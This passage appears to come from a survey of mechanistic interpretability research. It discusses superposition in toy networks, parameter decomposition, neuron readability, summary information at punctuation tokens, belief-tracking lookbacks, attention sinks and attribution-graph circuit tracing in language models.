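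In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, the latter of whom worked on that study, found a version of the problem in which superposition does seem to appear. They removed the residual connection, which removes M, and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. On average, two of the 100 inputs were active at a time. The network still learned only half the functions with squared errors, but it learned all 100 about equally well with fourth powers. The unevenness of the errors across features, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.999 for squared errors and between 0.028 and 0.046 for all five larger exponents they tried, from 2.5 to 8.

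The network gives each input a "codeword" of five to seven neurons. The input's weights to those neurons are large and positive, averaging 0.34, while its weights to the others are slightly negative, averaging −0.02. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, so only the combination identifies an input. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activation values that one input produced onto the neurons of another input's codeword. For every pair with codewords of equal length, the strongest output then belonged to the second input. They also replaced all the weights with a formula that uses only the codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, another for the rest and a scale for the decoder. The resulting loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, while the naive solution's loss was 28 times that of the trained network.

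This is much better evidence than a low loss alone, because the explanation predicts what happens when the researchers move the activations and nearly reproduces the network's performance. Some details are still unexplained, such as why the weights within a codeword vary.

Changing the loss has a large effect because it changes the penalty for interference. When codewords overlap, an active input leaks slightly into many outputs that should be zero. An error of 0.1 contributes 0.01 to a squared loss but only 0.0001 to a fourth-power loss, while an error of 1 contributes 1 to both. A fourth-power loss therefore penalizes small leaks much less, relative to ignoring a function altogether, than a squared loss does.

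In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) used a different task, the universal-AND problem. The network receives 100 yes-or-no inputs, three of which are on, and must report for every pair whether both are on. It has 1,000 neurons and a trained linear readout to compute these 4,950 functions. Earlier theoretical solutions connect each neuron to only a few inputs. Newgas found that training instead produces a dense circuit in which every neuron contributes to every output. Each neuron uses only two weight values, for example 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no discernible pattern in which inputs get which value.

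For any pair of inputs, this creates four groups of neurons. Group A has the positive weight for both inputs, groups B1 and B2 for just the first or just the second, and group C for neither. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on, their outputs are:

| Neurons | Neither input on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Group B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
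| Group B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Group C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four times (A − B1 − B2 + C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The readout can compute the last row, which is the AND of the two inputs. Other active inputs add noise, but each group has many neurons, so the readout can average most of it out. The same neurons are grouped differently for each pair, so they can be used for all 4,950 functions. The network used this dense circuit even when it had enough neurons to give every pair its own. The circuit stopped working when too many inputs were on. From about ten active inputs, training began to produce cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs and multiplying by 0.4.

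Most pairs have both inputs off, so Newgas also changed the loss to give the rarer cases extra weight, making pairs with zero, one and two active inputs count equally. Both positive results come from training that gave relatively little weight to errors on the many inactive outputs, while the negative result comes from ordinary squared error. Together, the results show that small networks can learn to share neurons among functions, and that whether they do depends on the loss. Language models are trained with a different loss, based on the probability of the next token, so none of the three studies shows what their MLP layers do.

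### Splitting the weights instead

Sparse autoencoders decompose a model's activations, but its computation depends on its weights, which parameter decomposition splits into simple parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents of the form u vᵀ. Each subcomponent reads one direction, v, and writes one direction, u, so its contribution for an input x is (v · x) u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

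The method requires the parts to add up to the original weights and minimizes how many are used on each input. Removing the unused parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, must not change the output. To enforce this, training includes an adversarial search for the removals that change the output most. This is stricter than requiring only that the output stay the same when all the unused parts are removed at once, since two parts that each affect the output could cancel each other out and pass that test.

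The method also discourages feature splitting. Suppose a decomposition had one part for cats in summer and another for cats in winter, and both read the same "cat" direction. On a summer text, only the summer part should be necessary, but leaving the winter part in place would double the signal. The output would then depend on whether the supposedly unnecessary winter part was present, which the method penalises.

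Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found less feature splitting than in transcoders (dictionaries trained to approximate what an MLP layer computes), and the subcomponents they found in attention layers usually spanned several heads. They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. The method is better suited to questions about how the model uses information because each part belongs to the model's own computation, whereas an autoencoder's entries belong to a second model. But this model is very small by current standards, and it is unknown how well the method works on a large one.

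### Are single neurons readable after all?

Interpretability researchers largely gave up on individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues, for example, described a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition is one possible explanation, but Shi and colleagues point out another. If a model stores two perpendicular features at 45° to the axes of two neurons, each feature activates both neurons even though the features don't overlap.

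*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread its best-known examples of superposition. In one of them, an image-model circuit that Olah and Cammarata found in 2019, a car feature seemed to spread over a group of dog neurons. Later neurons were supposed to read the car feature back out of the combination, but Cammarata now reports that nothing does. This objection carries weight because storing features in superposition is useful to a model only if later parts of the model can recover them.

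A neuron's positive and negative activations can mean different things, so Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Many poles that seem to mix several ideas turn out to have grown from one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one thing. A generous reader could find a similar chain of associations between almost any two concepts, so the figure needs a test that doesn't depend on such judgments.

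Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran some tests of this kind on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to tell apart. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also found that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

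Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, interpret neurons by their outputs rather than by the inputs that activate them. Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. To interpret these vectors, they use the Jacobian lens, which scores each vocabulary word by a vector's average first-order effect on the model's tendency to output that word now or later. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for two unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and promotes the word "John" in both cases.

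In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. A neuron can still serve different purposes in different contexts. The method also interprets each neuron's contribution through words, so it may miss contributions that affect later computation without promoting any particular word. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods can, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

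An explanation built from individually readable neurons may still be too long for anyone to follow. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and they use these neurons to trace circuits. Tigges and colleagues could remove the weakest 92.2% of the activations in their model's expert layers while raising its loss by only 2.9%. The group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted the neurons that each of 23 models needed to stay within the same 2.9% increase. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

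The evidence for readable neurons is compatible with superposition in the vectors that carry information between layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this combination in models near full capacity, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference and the residual stream needs compression most. It has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons writing to it. Linsefors also notes that parameter decomposition found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas superposition would suggest more. That count comes from one small model. If Linsefors is right, researchers could study an MLP layer neuron by neuron, but would still need a dictionary or other decoder to take apart a summary vector in the residual stream.

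## Summaries gathered at a single token

Punctuation is a natural place for a summary vector. In "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", the comma comes after the opening phrase, so attention from the comma can reach all of it. An attention head at the comma can put most of its weight on "hates" and add what it reads there to the comma's residual stream. A later head can then get John's dislike of parties from the comma without attending to "hates". Full stops and nouns can also hold summaries.

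This kind of gathering happens even within words. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) looks at words that Llama2-7B splits into two tokens. Patching the layer-1 attention output at the second token closed 53% of the gap between a run with the proper word and a comparison run, and no other single component had a larger effect.

However, later heads can also attend directly to "hates", so the comma might contain the sentiment without any later component reading it there. A probe at the comma would succeed whether or not a later component reads it.

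### Separating the two routes

Suppose the model must predict whether John will feel nervous or excited about a party. Let y be the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. Let w be the original words, w′ the same words with "loves" in place of "hates", and s(w) the comma's activations after the words w. Then y(w, s) is the margin when later positions read the words w and the comma s, and there are three effects to compare:

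total effect = y(w, s(w)) − y(w′, s(w′))

direct effect = y(w, s(w)) − y(w′, s(w))

mediated effect = y(w, s(w)) − y(w, s(w′))

To measure them, researchers patch the words and let the comma change too, then patch the words while holding the comma at its original value, then patch only the comma. Here is an invented example:

| Words | Comma | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | 4.0 |
| changed | original | 2.5 |
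| original | changed | 2.8 |
| changed | changed | 1.0 |

The total effect is 3.0, the direct effect 1.5 and the mediated effect 1.2. The direct and mediated effects add up to 2.7, and the remaining 0.3 is an interaction, calculated in the same way as for two removed heads. Because of this interaction, the comma's share of the total effect depends on whether the words have changed. It is 40% if we change the comma while the words stay original, and 50% if we change it after the words have changed (2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5).

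The comma has to stay fixed in every later layer, because otherwise attention can carry the changed sentiment into it. A "direct" effect is one that bypasses this comma, but it could still pass through another intermediate position, such as a later mention of John.

### Sentiment at commas and full stops

The first clear statement of the idea came from Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, who called it the "summarization motif". They started by looking for a direction that represents sentiment, using prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I loved it. Conclusion: This movie is". The simplest of their five methods was

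direction = average activation on positive adjectives − average activation on negative adjectives

The other four methods were clustering, principal component analysis, a linear probe, and learned-subspace patching, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as much as possible. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another. In Pythia-1.4b, patching along the direction from learned-subspace patching flipped the answer on all the template reviews and on 53.5% of phrases from real film reviews. The other four directions flipped the answer on only 12 to 17% of the real phrases. One direction captures much of sentiment but perhaps not all of it. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) explores whether the way a text uses sentiment also changes the representation.

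In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues traced the template task to nine heads. At the second "movie", heads 7.1 and 7.5 attend back to the adjective and the verb and write sentiment there. Head 8.5, at the final position, reads mainly from "movie". Head 9.2 reads from both "movie" and the original words, while heads 10.1 and 10.4 read mostly from the original words. Identifying both the heads that write the sentiment and the heads that read it provides evidence that it is used downstream. But the route through "movie" is minor. Patching the outputs of 7.1 and 7.5 only as they reach 8.5 and 9.2 changed the margin by 7% and 4%.

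The effect was larger on a harder task. Pythia-2.8b was given a passage about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them, and had to predict how one of them feels about a gala. Patching the phrases and their commas together reduced the margin by 75%. Patching the phrases with the commas held fixed reduced it by 38%, and patching the commas alone reduced it by 37%, so the two effects were about equal and almost additive. Tigges and colleagues also froze the attention patterns, which prevented the model from attending less to the patched commas. The experiment therefore measures how much the model relies on the commas with its attention fixed, not how well it could perform without them if its attention could adjust.

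They then put irrelevant text after each preference, such as a description of John's red hat, and compared the effects of patching the preference phrase and patching the full stop after it.

| Irrelevant tokens added | Effect of full stop ÷ effect of phrase |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

Tigges and colleagues suggest that summaries may become more important as models handle longer texts. This is plausible, but the ratio in the table would rise in the same way if the direct effect of a distant phrase faded while the effect of the full stop stayed the same.

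To test real film reviews, the researchers ablated the sentiment direction in Pythia-2.8b. They used only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%, with chance at 50%. Removing the direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy to 62%, a loss of 76% of the above-chance accuracy. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, or 36% of the above-chance accuracy, nearly half of the full effect. Commas look less important when measured by the margin, which fell by 71% when they removed the direction everywhere and by 18% when they removed it only at commas, about a quarter as much.

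Removing random directions changed both measures by less than 1%. Replacing the commas' entire activations with their average did about as much damage as removing only the sentiment direction from them, so the commas seem to contribute little else to this task. Both results are good evidence that the effect comes from sentiment, but they don't show that commas are special, since any word after "terrible" might pick up some of its sentiment. Removing the sentiment direction at an equal number of ordinary words, such as "the" and "and", would test whether commas carry more of it.

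The largest of these models has 2.8 billion parameters, and every label is positive or negative. In the template reviews, the adjective and the verb always agree, so a head that copies the sentiment of either one does as well as a head that combines them. The party stories require the model to track two people separately, but the comma needs to hold only one value per person. These experiments do not show that a comma can summarise the meaning of a phrase.

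In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) used sentences that require more context. In "Paul tried to call George but [blank] wasn't successful", the blank refers to Paul, but changing the last word to "available" makes it refer to George. They swapped activations between the two versions in ALBERT, a model that fills in blanks and can attend in both directions. In one sentence, swapping the activation at a comma had an early effect on the answer, and they suggest that the comma "may serve as a neutral site for aggregating phrase-level information". They found no systematic effect at final full stops. The changed word comes near the end of these sentences, so the comma was gathering information from later text, which is impossible in models like GPT-2.

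### Larger models and richer content

Researchers can recover far more than sentiment from punctuation in newer models. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from one token's activations. In OPT, Phi and Llama models, it worked best from determiners and punctuation and worst from nouns. Deleting punctuation from prompts lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 43.0% to 41.9% on a test of general knowledge and from 38.8% to 35.9% on questions about long texts. These drops are weak evidence that the model stores context in punctuation tokens, because deleting a comma also removes grammatical information and makes the text unusual.

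McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained decoders on the full stop's vector in seven language models. The decoders reproduced simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly. They typically got more than 85% of word lists and more than half of the complex sentences exactly right. A plain sum of word vectors couldn't support this, because it would be the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". McCoy and colleagues approximate the vector with a sum that pairs each word with its position:

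vector ≈ W (Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ represents a word, rᵢ represents its position counted from both ends of the text, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of fᵢ by every entry of rᵢ. The matrix W and the constant b turn the result into a vector of the right size. The decoders worked about as well on these approximations as on the real vectors, and often better on complex sentences.

This is an unusually precise account of how a vector can condense a sentence, but McCoy and colleagues point out that it doesn't show the language model uses the condensed information, since the decoder was a separate model. Simple sentences were also fully decodable after the first layer, so a single layer of attention that mixes earlier words into the full stop may be enough for a strong decoder to recover them.

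They therefore ran a second experiment in which GPT-OSS-20b had to produce the answers itself. When the model was given −2 + 3 × −4, they edited its activations to replace the 3 with an 8, and the model gave the answer to the new problem in 97.8% of such edits. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. But these edits covered all the tokens and layers that should contain the changed item. When they edited only the item's own token, replacing a word still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a different grammatical role worked much less well. In this model, a word's identity seems to stay mostly at the word, and information about structure is spread over many positions, which doesn't fit the idea that a single full stop holds the sentence for later use.

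The role of punctuation varies between models. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models to judge statements as true, false or unknown, then set activations to zero. Full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, in 1 of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model, and in none in Gemma. Some of the GPT-2 result is unsurprising, because the question mark ends the prompt, where one would expect the answer to form. In a better test, they swapped the activations at the first full stop between two prompts, for example from "Ben is purple." into "Dave is nice.", and asked the model whether Ben was purple. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, the effect peaked at layer 4, just as swapping the activations at the sentence's own words stopped having an effect. Information seems to move from the words to the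 full stop, although fine-tuning on the task may have helped create this pattern.

Rhyme gives the clearest contrast between stored and used information. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gave models the first line of a couplet, such as one ending in "fright". Linear probes at the line break after it could predict the rhyme in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. But replacing the line break's activation with one from a different rhyme had almost no effect at any layer in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which kept using the last word of the line to determine the rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched to using the line break. Around layer 30, replacing the last word's activation stopped changing the rhyme, and replacing the line break's activation began to redirect up to 63% of completions to the new rhyme.

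Ma and Rui traced the switch to five attention heads that copy information from the last word to the line break. Patching the top one, two or three heads did almost nothing, but patching all five redirected 46% of completions. A stricter version that let through only information from the last word redirected 57%. The results come from five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is far larger than the uncertainty.

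*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) also found differences among six vision-language models. In four of them, patching one vector at a colon moved a pointer to a different panel of an image in 65.5 to 84% of cases. In the other two, Gemma 3 and Idefics3, it did so in at most 38.5%. Evidence that one model relies on a single-token summary for one task therefore doesn't establish that other models do, or that the same model does for other tasks.

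### Looking up what a character believes

A model can also store a short reference at a token and leave the content where it is. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found this mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model must say what Carla believes the cup contains. By their account, it works like this:

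1. In layers 20 to 34, the characters and objects have ordering IDs, which encode whether each came first or second in the story.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the position of each drink also contains the IDs of its character and object, along with the drink's own ID. The word "coffee" is then linked to the second character and the second object.
3. The final position receives the IDs of the character and object in the question. Attention matches these with the IDs stored at the drinks, and retrieves the ID of the right drink, "second".
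4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses that ID to find the word "coffee" itself and copy it to the final position.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a "lookback". The IDs at the final position are the pointer, the matching IDs at the drink are the address, and the information that attention brings back is the payload.

To test step 4, they took the final position's activation from a second story with new drinks and the order reversed, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink. Inserting this activation into the original story after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", as expected if the activation contained the word. Inserting it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer". This was the first drink in the original story, which a pointer to "first" should retrieve, though it was the wrong answer for both stories. General context from the second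 story could hardly produce this result, so the test avoids the fault that Quirke found in transplanted addition heads.

The same model shows why holding a position fixed can be essential. Changing the IDs at the characters and objects changes both the pointer and the address, which still match, so the answer stays the same and the total effect is close to zero. Someone who patched only the characters and objects would have concluded that the model ignores their order. When Prakash and colleagues also held the drinks' activations fixed, only the pointer changed, and the answer flipped to the other drink. In effect, the answer depends on an exclusive-or, since changing either the pointer or the address alone flips it and changing both does not.

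A related problem arose when the story said that one character could see the other. Patching that sentence at layers 10 to 23 changed the answer, as did patching the question and answer tokens after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both were patched together. Prakash and colleagues explain this with a second pointer and address that have to match, although two characters are too few to establish exactly what the model retrieves.

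This is stronger evidence of downstream use than the comma experiments, because the explanation specifies what later layers read and correctly predicts unusual answers. The evidence comes from short, templated stories with two characters, with 80 examples per experiment. Other work points to similar steps. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) also separates finding the right slot from retrieving the word in it. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), a model that had to write a sentence of a given length used the length stored at one token only up to layer 18. Patching that token in later layers no longer changed the sentence's length, even if the token still contained the number.

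### Attention sinks and engineered summaries

Heavy attention to a comma isn't evidence that it holds a summary, because the comma may be an attention sink, a position that receives a large share of attention but carries little information. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists first tokens and strong delimiters as typical sinks. In an ordinary language model, the first token can't summarise the text that follows, because it can attend only to itself. Tigges and colleagues weighted attention by the length of the vectors that the heads read, which partly guards against mistaking sinks for summaries.

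Sinks also complicate ablation. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that in Llama-8B, the vectors that heads read from sinks point away from those of meaningful words, and suggests that sinks cancel the noise from weak attention. If so, setting a sink to zero could damage the output even if the sink contained nothing about the text. This is another reason to swap a full stop between prompts rather than delete it.

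Some sinks may carry information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to add information from one chosen token to every position, and the model learned to use that token as a sink that broadcasts to the rest. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) improved the performance of models that process text, sound and video by injecting information into their sinks. Neither result shows that language models normally summarise text this way, because the toy model's task required broadcasting and the researchers supplied the information in the larger models.

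Engineers can also build summary tokens deliberately. Gist tokens are extra tokens that a model learns to use in place of a longer prompt. *Memory Tokens* (2025) optimised the vector of one special token for each text, and Llama 3.1 8B then reproduced every test text from its token. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced only 1 of 20 texts in one of the sets. These results show how much text a model can recover from a single vector, but optimising a vector separately for each text can find vectors that the model would never produce when processing text.

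*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model make the summary, without any training. BOS is the special "beginning of sequence" token at the start of a prompt. While the model reads the prompt, the method lets this token attend to everything after it at one layer. Later tokens already attend heavily to the BOS token, so they can now read a mixture of the whole prompt there. In four vision-language models, this raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points over ordinary step-by-step prompting. Zhu and colleagues note that an earlier method, OutRo, got only marginal gains from the same change on questions about video and sound.

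This gain suggests that a model can use a summary if it has one, but the summary exists only because Zhu and colleagues removed a restriction that normally prevents it. The gain may instead come from a shift in attention. They found that removing the restriction also weakens the sink and directs more attention to the meaningful parts of the prompt, which could help regardless of what the first token contains. Replacing the first token's summary with a summary of an unrelated prompt would distinguish the two explanations, because the gain should disappear if the model is using the content.

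## Tracing condensed information through feature circuits

Unlike the experiments on commas and full stops, circuit tracing doesn't require an initial guess about where the model might keep a summary. Researchers pick an output, list the features that were active on the prompt, and estimate how much each feature affected the output and the other features. The result is a graph of features connected by arrows, which may contain a condensed intermediate step that nobody thought to look for. Whether the model itself takes that step depends on how accurately the features and arrows represent its computation.

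### Estimating thousands of effects at once

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built such graphs for Pythia-70M. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, then treated every feature in the resulting dictionaries as a part of the model. The dictionaries failed to reconstruct 1 to 15% of the variance, so they kept this error as a separate node to make the parts add up to the original activation.

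Activation patching measures each node's effect on a metric m. For the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", m can be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's effect is the change in m on the first prompt when we replace the node's activation with its value from the second.

Running the model once for every node would take too long. A faster estimate, called attribution patching, uses the gradient, which is the rate at which m changes as the node changes:

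effect(a) ≈ gradient × (a on the second prompt − a on the first)

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all nodes. The estimate assumes that m keeps changing at the same rate, which can be badly wrong. Suppose patching raises a from 0 to 3, and m = max(0, a − 1). The true effect is 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients, a slower method, averages the gradient over several points between the two values. With ten points, it gives 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. Marks and colleagues used it because the single-gradient estimate was too low for effects in the earliest layers. Both methods estimate the effect of changing one node at a time, so they can miss backups, just as single ablations do.

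To test a circuit, they fixed everything outside it at its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

In the baseline, every node is set to its average. On four kinds of subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance above this baseline, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Marks and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't quite fair, because a single error node is an entire vector. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model, so the circuits rely partly on nodes that nobody can interpret.

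One circuit determines the verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". In one of its two paths, features that detect the boundary of the relative clause help move the subject's number (singular or plural) to the end of the clause. This resembles the summaries at punctuation marks, and the researchers found it without choosing the position in advance. But they reduced the circuit to 86 nodes so that they could label it by hand, and its faithfulness was only 0.21.

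Researchers had a more practical success with a classifier trained to identify professions on data where gender predicted profession perfectly. They removed the features that a person judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. A person could therefore tell from the features' labels what the classifier would stop relying on once those features were removed.

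### Building an attribution graph

To trace the computation through the MLP layers as well, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaces them with transcoders, which are trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

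Anthropic researchers trained up to 10 million cross-layer features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. When these features replaced the research model's MLP layers, its top prediction matched the original model's on half of the test prompts, which excluded very easy predictions. Cross-layer features make graphs shorter because one feature can represent something that the model amplifies across several layers, but they can also hide steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with separate transcoders for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer graph did not.

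Matching the original model on half of the prompts isn't enough to explain a particular answer, so the next step is to add error nodes, which supply the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs on the chosen prompt. The corrected model then reproduces the original's output exactly, though not necessarily by the same mechanism. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so if the dictionary missed a summary, the graph wouldn't show where it came from. For example, when Haiku refused a disguised request to write malware, nearly all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

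Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation at the values they had on that prompt. What one feature contributes to another is then a simple product:

edge(s → t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

The edges into a feature add up to its input, and the feature is active if this input exceeds its threshold. Freezing attention makes this addition possible, but the graph then can't show why information moved. On "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Haiku has an arrow from the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show that attention went to the first "Sally" because the name had followed "Aunt".

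Linear edges also can't show a conjunction, because AND and OR look the same. If two active features each contribute 1 to the input of a third, the graph has the same two arrows whether the third feature's threshold is 1.5 (AND) or 0.5 (OR). Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 includes a conjunction, a feature that detects one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. The researchers first thought, from examples of text, that it represented sums ending in 5. They corrected this mistake by plotting the feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. There is no such complete set of inputs to plot for a feature about, say, harmful requests.

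A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so most of the graph has to go. To rank the nodes, the method takes the absolute size of every edge and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The method keeps the nodes that most influence the output. In one example, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. This score is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features still in the graph.

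### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The last two steps are to group similar features by hand and to test the resulting explanation on the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) illustrates both with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could identify the state and then recall its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contains both routes. Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", and direct arrows also run from Dallas to Austin.

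"Texas" in this explanation is a supernode, a group of features that the researchers put together. One of its members responds to text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with the question. Grouping is a sensible response to feature splitting, since there may be no single feature that covers everything about Texas. But it can also create the summary that the explanation attributes to the model. The simplified graph would have a single node labelled "Texas" even if several features affected the answer separately and no later component treated them as a unit. Ameisen and colleagues choose groups according to the claim they want to illustrate and describe the process as somewhat subjective. They tried automatic clustering, but it couldn't produce all the groupings they needed.

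Lindsey and colleagues guarded against this by fixing the groups before they measured the effects of any intervention. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and those that promote "Austin", but left the features that promote capitals in general almost unchanged. Suppressing the "capital" features produced the opposite pattern. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

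The swap is the best evidence that the Texas group works as an intermediate step, because the explanation predicts a specific wrong answer. The suppression results are weaker than they look, because with attention frozen, the intervention uses the same linear weights as the graph, so a direct arrow between two features almost guarantees the predicted effect. The indirect effects and the final answer are the informative results. Changing the output also often required pushing features to negative values instead of setting them to zero, so the size of the change doesn't measure how much the normal answer depends on Texas and how much on the shortcut.

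Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more systematically on the 18-layer model. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When they disturbed both the original model and its replacement, the changes pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine of about 0.8, but diverged over further layers. Explanations of long chains are therefore less reliable than explanations of nearby steps.

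Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. In another of these examples, Haiku summarizes information at a single token. When it wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break before the second line. Steering these features changed the couplet's final word only when the researchers steered them there. In this respect, Haiku resembles Gemma-3-27B rather than the models that keep using the last word of the line. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the dictionary missed them or because the model doesn't always plan.

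Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, made grouping much cheaper by having GPT-5 mini describe each feature and sort the descriptions into groups. This cost about 5 to 60 cents per graph, while annotating a graph by hand can take one to two hours. They tested the procedure on graphs from the open model Gemma-2-2B for 100 questions about capitals, such as the one about Dallas, and it found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. Doubling the group's activation raised the probability of the right answer, and setting the activation to zero lowered that probability.

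The 97% covers a single type of question with a well-known circuit, so it is not an improvement on "about a quarter". In an open-ended search through graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, another language model selected ten for human review, and two were interesting. Automatic grouping can also produce made-up summaries. GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and the model's top predictions, so it can infer that a question about Dallas should involve Texas. It isn't given the arrows between features or the features' layers and positions. Steering shows that the groups affect the answer, but a simple further check would be to withhold the prompt and count how many of the 97 groups remain. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

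### Recovering the reason for attention

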